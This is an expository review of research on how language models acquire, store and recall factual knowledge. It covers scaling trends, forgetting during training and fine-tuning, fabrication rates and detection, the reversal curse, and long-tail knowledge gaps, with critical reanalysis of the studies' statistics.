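In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) gave every model the same 1,400 questions, divided equally among seven tiers. This is Bojie Li of the startup Pine AI, not Allen-Zhu's co-author. A first-tier question asks for the capital of Norway, and a seventh-tier one asks where the Bolshaya Khopa, a river in northern Russia, flows. Many of the hardest questions are about a computer scientist's field and work.

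Li removed 89 questions that were ambiguous or had a wrong answer key and compared 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by 15.9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters, and size explained 91% of the variance in accuracy. Size explained only 60% in Smith and colleagues' main fit, but Li averaged each model's score over all the questions, which removes much of the noise. When Smith and colleagues averaged over topics, size explained 79%.

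Both studies also included mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Li found that these models' total parameter count predicted their accuracy better than the number of parameters used per token, as one would expect if facts are spread across the whole model.

Being famous isn't enough for a subject's details to be well known. Li compared questions about names with questions about founding or opening years, and used the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover something as a measure of fame:

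| Wikipedia editions | Correct on names | Correct on years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 30% | 26% |
| 6 to 15 | 61% | 53% |
| 16 or more | 73% | 47% |

Texts about a famous bridge nearly always name it, but few give the year it opened. The last row covers only 39 questions, so the drop in the final column may be noise. The wider gap still fits the idea that each fact itself has to appear often enough. Founding years were easier for journals, and harder for towns, than their fame would predict. Li suggests this is because citations are full of journals' names and dates, whereas a town's founding date often appears only in the history section of its Wikipedia page.

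### Little change at a fixed size

Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 to test whether newer models hold more facts per parameter. At a fixed size, accuracy on factual questions rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which isn't distinguishable from no change (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33). Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions that require reasoning, rose by about 2 points a month at a fixed size.

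Li compares the result with the "Densing Law", a proposed trend in which the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halves about every 3.5 months. On these questions, that would mean a gain of 1.29 points a month, which the data clearly rule out. A slower gain is still possible. The top of the confidence interval is about 4 points a year, roughly what a model would gain from 1.8 times as many parameters.

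Li scores refusals the same as wrong answers, which could hide an improvement because some newer models refuse more often. But an earlier version of the study penalized wrong answers and not refusals, and it also found no improvement. Sturb and LawrenceC reanalyzed that version on the forum LessWrong in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026). The result held when they controlled for the developer, left out models that use thinking and changed the scoring.

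Li's size estimates for closed models did not hold up as well. Sturb and LawrenceC corrected the scoring and removed ambiguous questions, which cut the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised paper gives a range of 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5.

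### How the questions shape the trend

Li sorted the questions into tiers using six reference models, from Qwen 2.5 0.5B to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second doesn't. Li dropped any question that a stronger reference model missed and a weaker one got right, which removed about 15% of the candidates.

Li filters out such questions because they are usually ambiguous. But the filter would also remove any fact that smaller models know and larger ones get wrong, and such facts would count against the size trend. The benchmark therefore can't show whether scaling ever causes models to lose facts.

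The filter probably didn't create the trend, however. If accuracy on the dropped questions didn't depend on size, putting them back would reduce the gain per tenfold increase in parameters from 15.9 points to about 13.5. If accuracy on them fell with size as fast as it rises on the others, the gain would still be about 11 points.

How much scores rise with model size depends largely on how Li balanced the tiers. By design, the smallest reference model gets only the first tier right, for a score of 14%. The fifth reference model, Kimi K2.5, has about a trillion parameters and gets five tiers right, for 71%. That is a gain of 57 points over a 2,000-fold difference in size, or 17 points per tenfold increase, close to the 15.9 that Li reports. A benchmark with more questions about common facts would have a different slope. Models from other developers also fall near the same line, which is stronger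 evidence that size matters because the design didn't guarantee it.

### An apparent ceiling in older models

Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion after studying two older families of open models, OPT and Pythia. In January 2024, Marín tested them on 250 mathematics questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. Accuracy stayed between 19% and 20.4% as models grew from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, even though loss fell by 31%. Marín concluded that increasing model size beyond 1 billion to 2 billion parameters does little to improve performance on knowledge-intensive tasks in these families.

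The conflict with Smith and Li arises mostly because questions on abstract algebra and college mathematics require working out an answer as well as recalling facts. The scores were also below the 25% expected from random guessing, so there's little evidence that any of the models could do the task.

The scores are also too similar to come from random guessing. On 250 questions, random guessers would typically score 2 or 3 points above or below 25%, but these models all scored within about a point of one another. They may have kept choosing the same letter whatever the question. Marín also suspects a systematic bias but didn't look for its cause.

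The loss fell from 3.1 to 2.1, but the larger models may only have got better at recognizing the answer format, without gaining any knowledge. If the loss is measured on the answer letter, the typical probability of the correct letter rose from about 4.5% to 12%. That is still below the 25% a model could give each letter if it knew only that the next token should be A, B, C or D.

Other results in the study are hard to reconcile with a ceiling at 20%. In a second experiment, Marín reports baseline MMLU scores of 50% and 43.8% for two of the OPT models. These scores match 8/16 and 7/16, so that test may have had only 16 questions.

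Pythia models improve beyond 2 billion parameters on at least one other task. *Pythia* (2023) reports that accuracy on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, rose from 59.2% at 1.4 billion parameters to 68.4% at 12 billion. LAMBADA mostly tests how well a model uses context, though, so this doesn't show that the larger models knew more facts.

Marín's flat line looks more like the bottom of a curve, before scores start to rise, than the top, where they level off. Smith and colleagues' data have a similar flat stretch, where Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 4B both scored 0.08 and Qwen3 8B scored 0.05. These three results alone would show no benefit from eight times the parameters, but the largest models in the same families scored between 0.29 and 0.70.

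## What more training data changes

"More data" can mean text with more distinct facts, text that repeats some facts more often, or longer training. In an invented example, a model trains on a million facts, each stated in one text, and makes ten passes through the set. The other rows of the table change one thing at a time.

| Training data | Exposures per fact | Texts between exposures |
|---|---|---|
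| 1 million facts, 10 passes | 10 | 1 million |
| 10 million facts, 10 passes | 10 | 10 million |
| 1 million facts, 100 passes | 100 | 1 million |
| 1 million facts, 10 passes, 100,000 facts repeated 10 times per pass | 100 for repeated facts, 10 for others | 190,000 for repeated facts, 1.9 million for others |

Longer training shows a model each fact more times, but not at shorter intervals. Repeating some facts more often shortens the intervals between their appearances but lengthens them for other facts. These intervals matter because models partly forget a fact between appearances. A larger sample of the web usually combines these changes, since it adds obscure facts and also repeats well-known ones.

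### Training on a known set of facts

In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) trained models only on facts from a database, Google's Knowledge Graph, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as an album, "track" and a song title. The models had 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters. The two main training sets had about 6.5 million and 65 million facts, and each fact appeared once per pass through the data. The team gave each model a subject and a relation, and counted its answer as a fabrication if the training data didn't list that object for the pair.

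For a given training set, larger models and longer training led to fewer fabrications. But at the same model size and number of passes, models fabricated more when they had more facts to learn. Models needed at least 20 passes to get close to the lowest fabrication rate for their size, whereas developers usually make one pass or a few. Even the largest model, after the longest training, got about 5% of the smaller set wrong.

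A lack of capacity probably doesn't explain that 5%. Allen-Zhu and Li measured a capacity of about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures. At that rate, the largest model had about 250 bits for each fact in the smaller set, far more than a name or date needs. The smallest model had only half a bit. Greedy sampling cut the rate to about 1.5%, so much of the 5% came from random sampling. However, many questions had several right answers, such as who wrote a paper, and the model named fewer of them with greedy sampling.

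Every model fabricated answers at least half the time when asked about facts left out of training, and the rate eventually rose with more than 20 passes over the training data. Repetition improved recall of the training facts but could make guesses about other facts worse. The models could not have worked out many of the omitted facts from the rest, and they hadn't learned to decline to answer.

Hron and colleagues suggest that more text usually helps ordinary language models because it repeats facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why repetition matters. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

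### Detecting the fabrications that remain

Hron and colleagues also trained detectors to judge whether a model's answers were fabricated. They scored the detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that were fabrications) and recall (the share of fabrications that were flagged). Scores were lower for larger models, and the researchers concluded that larger models' fabrications are harder to detect.

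This score depends on how common fabrications are, although they say it doesn't. Suppose a detector flags 90% of fabrications and 5% of correct answers. If half of all answers are fabrications, about 95% of its flags are right. If only 5% are fabrications, about 49% are right, even though the detector is just as good at telling the two apart. A detector that flags answers at random would score about 0.5 in the first case and 0.05 in the second.

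Larger models fabricate less, so their detectors' scores would tend to fall even if each fabrication were as easy to spot as before. The result suggests that users should trust a warning less when fabrications are rare, but it doesn't show that the fabrications themselves are more convincing. The pairwise measure K from *Inside-Out* would have avoided this problem because it doesn't depend on how common wrong answers are.

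Some kinds of fabrication remain common in larger models. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on coding requests that they couldn't properly fulfil. When the requested task was theoretically impossible, the fabrication rate fell from 84% for models with up to 7 billion parameters to 32% for models with at least 80 billion. When prompts involved plausible but nonexistent JavaScript or Rust packages, the largest models still fabricated 85% of the time.

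OpenAI's two gpt-oss models give a cleaner comparison because they differ mainly in size. When asked about plausible but nonexistent things, the smaller model fabricated 79% of the time and the larger one 80%. A model can use general knowledge to rule out an impossible program, but to reject a plausible package name, it has to recognize that it has never seen the name. Size seems to help much less with that.

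### How a model picks up a fact

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) followed individual facts through training. They took partly trained OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and continued their pretraining on ordinary text. Every 100 steps, they inserted passages about fictional things, such as a government of Mars. Each passage appeared ten times in the same words, ten times in different words, or once.

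The probability of the right answer rose after each exposure to a fact and then fell. It fell by roughly the same amount from step 10 to step 100 as from step 100 to step 1,000. A model therefore learns a fact when the gains add up faster than they fade. Identical copies produced larger gains than paraphrases, but those gains faded faster, and the two ended up about level.

The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure to a fact than the smaller one did. A model that had already seen 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one that had seen 170 billion, though the longer training had given it more chances to learn a fact.

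Chang and colleagues propose that a model will never learn a fact, however long it trains, if the fact is so rare that the model loses what it gained from each exposure before the next one. This would help explain why models miss rare facts, but the team estimated the limit by extending a fitted line, not by testing such long gaps. Models trained on Hron and colleagues' smaller set learned most of the facts even though each came up only once every 2,600 steps, but that training data was much simpler than ordinary text.

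Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (*How do language models learn facts?*, 2025) studied an earlier stage, before a model can recall anything. They trained small models on invented biographies and tested them on new wordings. The models first learned which answers were common, such as popular birthplaces. Their performance then plateaued at the best level possible from knowing how common each answer is, but nothing about any particular person. The models started to recall facts about individuals only after this plateau.

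The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people, so adding distinct facts delayed the start of recall. During the plateau, the models gradually learned to direct their attention, the mechanism that carries information between positions in a text, towards the person's name. To test whether this mattered, the team trained a new model using the attention patterns of one that had finished the plateau, and the new model had no plateau.

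The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared more often than others, but the models then learned about the rarest people more slowly. Training on a small group first and then on everyone increased the models' total knowledge by the end of training.

In this experiment, the models at first spread their guesses across possible answers. Once they could recall people they had seen, they also began to give specific, confident wrong answers about people they hadn't. They were still less confident about unfamiliar people than about familiar ones, so some sign of the knowledge gap remained.

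### What longer training can't recover

In the loss formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, unlimited training data would remove the term B/D^β but leave A/N^α, the loss from having only N parameters. A small enough model would therefore never catch up with a much larger one. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) investigated what the smaller model fails to learn.

They trained simple networks on a mixture of 32 mathematical tasks, some much more common than others. In their analysis, a network with room for N features ends up with the N features that have the highest utility:

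u = π × λ

Here π is how often the task appears and λ is how much the feature matters for that task. If a task makes up 1% of the data and its main feature has λ = 0.5, that feature's utility is 0.005. A minor feature with λ = 0.01 from a task that makes up 60% of the data has a utility of 0.006, so it takes priority. Training ten times longer didn't reduce the loss any further.

Small networks learned something from each exposure to a rare task, but training on the common tasks then erased it. Larger networks had already learned the common tasks so well that further training on them changed little, so the gains on rare tasks lasted. The team found a similar pattern in OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, where only the larger ones learned new tasks that were both rare and complex. The experiments tested tasks rather than single facts, so the results support Chang and colleagues'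 account of forgetting only indirectly.

Training a model of fixed size on more distinct text also changes what it stores. Morris and colleagues found that once the text exceeds a model's capacity, the model memorizes the same total amount, spread over more examples. It keeps less detail about each example and more of the general patterns that help it predict new text.

### New facts can damage old ones

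Developers can also add facts after pretraining by fine-tuning. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their models on biographies of new people, recall of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new people. Mixing in some of the old biographies reduced the final damage but didn't prevent the initial collapse. The attention patterns hardly changed, which suggests that fine-tuning damaged the stored facts rather than the mechanism for looking them up.

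*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* tested this on models pretrained on ordinary text. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. They then tested it on other facts that it had known before:

| Fine-tuning | Accuracy on new facts | Accuracy on other old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | Not taught | 95.8% |
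| Known and new facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Known and new facts, changing only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Known and new facts, with self-distillation | Within 1.5 points of ordinary fine-tuning | About 91% |

Self-distillation penalizes the model when its output probabilities move away from those of an earlier copy of itself. With this penalty, the model learned nearly all the new facts and forgot much less.

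The researchers also found evidence that the forgetting came from interference between similar facts, not from a lack of room. When they taught the model about invented places with realistic names, such as Bergadena, it started making mistakes about real cities such as Milan. The forgetting grew with the number of new facts, but even a million facts about random strings of characters caused almost none.

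*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarizes earlier work with consistent results: after a model learns new facts, the answers it learned become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

### Recognizing a fact before producing it

A model can also forget unevenly, so that it still recognizes a fact but can no longer produce it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish three kinds of gap between producing and verifying an answer in *The Future of Facts*. A factual gap occurs when a model can verify a fact it can't produce, much as a person may recognize a name they couldn't recall. A computational gap occurs when a solution is easier to check than to find, and an aesthetic gap occurs when a model can recognize better writing than it can produce. They studied factual gaps because they could control which facts a model saw and mark its answers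 objectively.

Researchers invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten sentences about each. They fine-tuned eight models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters on these sentences. Then they tested whether the models could supply each answer, accept the right answer and reject a wrong one. The training data contained none of these question formats.

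Every model learned to verify the facts before it could produce them. At some points in training, verification was well above chance while production was near zero. The gap usually closed with more training, and larger models closed it faster. Phi-4 Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, never fully closed it. The loss fell steadily throughout, so it didn't show the gap opening or closing.

Next, the researchers trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences. The models soon could no longer produce the invented facts, but their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off, at a higher level in larger models. In another experiment, the researchers kept the original facts but changed the answers in all the training sentences, without stating that the old answers were wrong. The models switched to producing the new answers, but when asked to verify, they accepted both the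 new answer and the old one.

The team then tested commercial models on stock-market closing levels, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. GPT 5.4 produced the right score for about 50% of basketball games from around 2013. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Suppose two people disagree about a score and one is right. If the model checks both scores independently, it will accept only the right one about 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. Otherwise, it will accept both or reject both.

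However, much of the apparent gap averaged over all three subjects comes from guessing. Random guesses score 50% on verification but almost nothing on production. The last column below shows the verification scores corrected for guessing, using the same formula as for multiple-choice tests but with two options instead of three.

| Model | Facts produced | Verification score | Share known, after removing guesses |
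|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 46% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 34% |

The first and last columns nearly match. Davidson and colleagues report that the gap is wider in smaller models, but guessing alone would produce that pattern, because a model that knows fewer facts has to guess at more of them. The averages may hide real gaps on particular subjects. For the basketball games, the same correction gives 68%, well above the 50% that GPT 5.4 could produce. The controlled experiments are stronger evidence that verification comes first.

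Extra thinking didn't help the models produce more facts. It made GPT 5.4 mini more likely to accept statements, true or false. The share of true statements it accepted rose from 71% to 91%, while the share of false ones it rejected fell from 54% to 43%.

### Missing pages and failed learning

When a model gets a fact wrong, its developers need to know whether the training text lacked the fact or the model failed to learn it. The Russian technology company Yandex investigated this in its technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). Yandex first compared a smaller model that could search the web with a larger one that couldn't. The smaller model did much better on short factual questions, which means that many of the answers the larger model lacked were available online.

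The developers then gathered useful pages from the top five search results for the test questions and confirmed that training on these pages improved scores. Only 35% of the pages were already in their training data. Another 24% had been collected but filtered out, and 41% had never been collected. The selection of text therefore left large gaps before training began. These figures don't show what share of the model's errors came from missing text, because another page may have contained the same fact.

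To study failed learning, the developers kept a set of encyclopedia pages fixed and changed only how they presented them. With the original pages repeated, the model scored 59.5% on questions about Wikipedia facts. Adding rewritten versions raised the score by 4.6 points, and adding both rewrites and question-answer pairs raised it by 6.9 points. The facts were the same in each case, so the gain came from how they were presented.

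When Yandex trained for longer on a much larger body of text, the expected gains didn't appear, and some scores were lower than in the shorter runs. Yandex attributes this to dilution, since each useful fact made up a smaller share of the text. More passes didn't solve the problem, which is what one would expect if the spacing between exposures matters. Rewriting about 30% of a broader collection of factual pages did help. In a short run, it raised the score on HardMultiQA, Yandex's own test of harder questions in Russian, by about 3 points.

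The finished model has 80 billion parameters and scored 67.9% on HardMultiQA, compared with 65.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, which has 284 billion. On TriviaQA, a set of English trivia questions, it scored 79.0%, compared with DeepSeek's 89.4%. Careful data selection let the smaller model beat the larger one on the facts its developers cared about most, but not on facts in general.

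## Facts that are stored but not recalled

A model can get a question wrong even when the answer is stored in its parameters. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. One example is the question of which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model that can't name the band, Oasis, may not have stored the fact, or it may be able to say where Oasis first played but not which band first played at the Boardwalk. More parameters or more data could supply a missing fact, but they may not help a model recall a fact it has already stored.

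### Separate tests for storage and recall

The team wanted a test that works on commercial models, whose parameters are secret, so they defined encoding by what a model can do. They take a fact from Wikipedia, and a completion test gives the model the page's text up to the answer. For example, one page says that three former members of Friends Again formed the band Love and Money along with the bassist Bobby Paterson, so the text stops right after "bassist". A contextual test gives the same truncated passage and then asks for the bassist's name. The model encodes the fact if it passes either test.

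To count as knowing the fact, the model has to answer four questions without the passage. Two direct questions ask for the bassist, one in wording close to Wikipedia's and one in everyday wording. Two reverse questions name Paterson and ask for the band, one in each kind of wording.

The team collects eight answers to each question q. The grade g(q) is the fraction of answers that are correct, after excluding any that are only partly right or impossible to judge.

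Encoded: g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two tests with the source text

Known: g(q) > 0.5 for all four questions without it

The team always tests encoding without thinking, because a model that thinks could work out an answer it hadn't stored. They test knowing both with and without thinking, which gives five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No |
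| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with thinking |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking |

Models very rarely knew a fact without thinking that they hadn't encoded. Calderon and colleagues treat those cases as noise.

### What 13 models stored and recalled

The benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked them from Wikipedia pages, wrote the questions and used Google Search to filter out questions with more than one answer. The researchers checked 237 facts that four strong models had all failed on and removed 43. They chose facts that models were likely to have encoded, so the results don't show what share of all facts a model stores.

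They asked 13 models ten questions about each fact, including four multiple-choice versions. They collected eight answers per question, with and without thinking, for a total of about 4.5 million answers. The table shows seven of the models. I calculated the last column from the others.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Recall failure | Direct recall as a share of encoded facts |
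|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 28.9% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8% | 23.6% | 7.4% | 32.8% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 47% |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.8% | 43.5% | 20.3% | 19.0% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 74% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encode 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they fail to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts. With thinking, they still fail on 11% or 12%.

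In Calderon and colleagues' tests of the Gemma 3 family, larger models were better at both storing facts and recalling the ones they had stored. The 27-billion-parameter model encoded over five times as many facts as the 1-billion-parameter model, and it directly recalled 47% of the facts it had encoded, compared with 6% for the smaller model. The share of all tested facts that were encoded but not directly recalled still rose from 13% to 40%, because the larger model had encoded so many more facts. The researchers nevertheless conclude that scaling mainly improves encoding and doesn't necessarily improve recall.

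The mix of failures did change with model size. Of the facts that the smallest Gemma model couldn't recall even with thinking, 87% were encoding failures, compared with only 42% for the largest.

### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

It is easier to pass one of two tests than all of four. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, and the source text gives it no help at all. Then:

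Encoded: 1 − 0.1² = 99%

Known: 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

The model would seem to have trouble recalling a third of its facts, even though recall was no harder than completion. GPT-5's actual figures, 95% and 62%, look similar.

A model that misses a fact in one wording will often miss it in another, so real tests aren't independent. If a model always passed all six tests or failed all six, the definitions would create no gap. GPT-5's results fall between independence and this all-or-nothing pattern. Among the facts it encoded, it answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% and both reverse questions for 74%. If success in the two directions were independent, it would have answered all four correctly for 61%. If it had answered the direct questions for every fact whose reverse questions it got right, the figure would be 74%. The actual figure is about 65%, which is closer to independence.

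GPT-5 fails to recall about 35% of encoded facts when recall requires answering both direct and reverse questions, but only 17% when it requires just the direct ones. The reverse requirement accounts for about half of its measured recall failures. Even 17% is slightly too high, because the model must answer both direct questions to count as recalling a fact, but pass only one of two encoding tests to count as having encoded it.

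Calderon and colleagues ran several checks, but none changes this rule:

- They raised the pass mark from 0.5 to as high as 0.99. The best models still encoded nearly all the facts, and recall failures remained common.
- They had GPT-5 grade a sample of 4,160 answers, and it agreed with the original grader on 98.2%.
- They resampled the answers and found that eight per question were enough to fix a model's overall pass rate to within half a percentage point.
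- They ran 104 statistical tests comparing the two wordings and found no significant difference.

The comparison shows only that the wordings are equally hard on average. A model could answer 90% of the questions correctly with each wording but miss different facts with each, and the all-of-four rule would count both sets of misses.

The source passages, which average 116 words, could also help a model guess a fact it hasn't stored. The team tried to exclude guessable answers, and the smallest model passed for only 14% of facts, so easy guesses can't explain most of the result, though larger models are probably better at guessing.

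### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues also compared facts from the most viewed fifth of pages with facts from the least viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Among the encoded facts, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points. The researchers conclude that the best models have stored most of the rare facts but have trouble recalling them. The encoding gap was much larger for small models such as Gemma 3 4B, as one would expect if they lacked storage capacity.

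The definitions affect this comparison too, because an any-of-two rule shrinks differences between high pass rates and an all-of-four rule stretches them. If the tests were independent, Gemini's results would imply these pass rates on a single test:

| Test | Popular facts | Rare facts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test with the source text | 93% | 77% | 16 points |
| One question without it | 96% | 89% | 7 points |

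On these figures, the encoding gap would be larger. The table can't be quite right, since it implies that the source text makes a fact harder to produce, but it does show that the gaps of 5 and 21 points aren't directly comparable. Pass rates for each question would show more clearly whether rarity affects recall more than storage.

### The reversal curse

Language models were known to do poorly on questions that reverse the order in which they learned a fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts. Thirty of these gave the description before the name, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", and each appeared in 30 wordings. When new questions gave the description and asked for the name, the model was right 96.7% of the time. For other facts, which it had seen only with the name first, it answered the same kind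 of question correctly at most 0.1% of the time, and it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name. The pattern held for GPT-3 models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name a parent of each of 1,000 celebrities. It was right 79% of the time, correctly naming Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, for example. When they reversed the pairs it got right and asked for the parent's famous child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten tries was enough. They call this result tentative because they couldn't see the training data. The reversed question is also about a rarer subject, since few texts start from Pfeiffer and lead to Cruise.

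In WikiProfile, 12 of the 13 models recalled fewer facts when questions were asked in reverse. But on multiple-choice versions, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine models did better on them. Calderon and colleagues infer that models store the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

A simpler explanation is that the options for a reverse question include the right answer, such as Love and Money. A model can start from that name and check whether the band's bassist was Bobby Paterson, which is the direct question. It could therefore do well on multiple-choice questions even if it had stored the fact in only one direction.

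Other experiments support the idea that models store facts in one direction. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied training methods that reduce the reversal curse by having a model fill in missing words. These methods worked only if the model had to predict the name at the start of the fact during training. The hidden states looked as if the model had stored the two directions as separate entries. In a controlled study, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), models learned that two relations were inverses, so word order was the likelier cause of their failures. Training on both orders almost eliminated the difference between the two directions.

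Adding more text may not solve the reversal curse, because many facts are rare. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, note that it persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They greatly improved performance on reversal tasks by training models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed only the fine-tuning data and raised a 1-billion-parameter model's success rate from near zero to 50%. Some of the recall failures in WikiProfile may therefore involve facts that a model stored in one direction and never learned in the other.

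### What thinking recovers

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and less than 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones, and GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones.

It isn't obvious why thinking should help with a question like where Oasis first played, which takes no reasoning. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations:

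- Thinking might make answers more varied, so that a right one turns up more often by chance.
- It might let the model infer the answer from other facts, such as that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a club there.
- It might help the model find the stored fact, perhaps by bringing up related details first.

More variety alone would produce occasional right answers, not consistent ones. Models trained to think became more consistent, so the team rules out variety as the main reason for the improvement. Gemma 3 models, which were only prompted to think, did show the pattern expected from more variety. They were more likely to get at least one of the eight answers right, but less likely to get nearly all of them. The benefit may therefore depend on training, although the Gemma models also differ from the others in size and data.

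The team favors the explanation that thinking helps models recall stored facts, because it helped much more with encoded facts than with others. But facts that a model hasn't encoded are probably harder in general, and the model may also know fewer related facts to infer them from. The reported gains are also slightly too high, because the profiles don't subtract the facts that a model knew without thinking but not with it.

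### A long tail that most models don't know

Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about storage. They collected 791,060 facts about Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia and wrote a question about each in Arabic and English. They asked five open models, with 8 billion to 120 billion parameters, every question eight times. They then labelled the facts using a simpler version of SliCK. When all eight answers are valid, a fact is known if at least six are right, weak if two to five are right, and unknown otherwise.

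The models didn't know most of the facts. The unknown share ranged from 67% for gpt-oss-120B in English to 93% for Llama 3.1 8B in Arabic. Even among the most popular tenth of facts, it was at least 58% for every model. The automatic grader was too strict and rejected some correct answers, so these figures are somewhat too high. Its total error rate was between 4.6% and 13.4% for the four models that the team checked.

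A larger model knew more but still missed most of the facts:

| Model | Known in Arabic | Known in English | Unknown in Arabic | Unknown in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 6.5% | 10.0% | About 88% | About 88% or less |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.9% | 17.0% | 83.1% | 80.0% |

The unknown shares for the 12B model are estimates based on the roughly 12% of questions across both languages that it got right at least some of the time.

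Of the facts labeled unknown for the 31B model, 98% were also labeled unknown for the 12B model. The other 2% make up roughly one in seven of the facts the 12B model could answer, because it could answer few. Much of this apparent loss could be noise. When Gemma 4 12B gave eight new answers for each of about 5,000 facts, 98.9% of unknown labels and 93.3% of known labels stayed the same, but only 59.6% of weak labels did.

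Different models had similar gaps, partly because each model didn't know most of the facts. Of the facts unknown to at least one of two models from different families, 75% to 91% were unknown to both. The same measure for known facts was only 16% to 61% in Arabic. But the known facts overlapped 5 to 12 times as much as expected by chance, and the unknown facts only 1.1 to 1.6 times as much. Aijaz and colleagues suggest that all the models lacked the same training text, but they couldn't examine that text.

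They also trained linear probes to tell known facts from unknown ones by reading the hidden state just before the model started to answer. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the probe scored 0.953 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.923 for Gemma 4 12B and 0.890 for Gemma 4 31B. Probes that used only a question's length or a fact's popularity scored 0.60 at most. The hidden-state probes scored lower on larger models, but there were only three models, and each had its own set of known facts. The largest model's set may have included more borderline facts, which would be harder to classify.

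Thinking helped only a little. It raised the share of facts known to Gemma 4 12B from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English. For gpt-oss-120B, raising the thinking effort from low to high used about 20 times as many tokens and added only 4.6 points in Arabic. Both models wrote about twice as much thinking for unknown facts as for known ones. Nearly all of the thinking about unknown facts led to wrong answers, largely because of how unknown facts are defined.

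### Why the two studies can both be right

The two sets of facts differ greatly in difficulty. Gemma 3 27B directly recalled 36% of the facts in WikiProfile, which required four correct answers per fact. Gemma 4 31B is newer and slightly larger, but it got just 17% of the Arab-culture facts right in English, even though each fact required only one correct answer per language. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models had probably stored, whereas Aijaz and colleagues chose a subject they expected to be hard. The strongest models on WikiProfile were also commercial ones, which Aijaz and colleagues didn't test.

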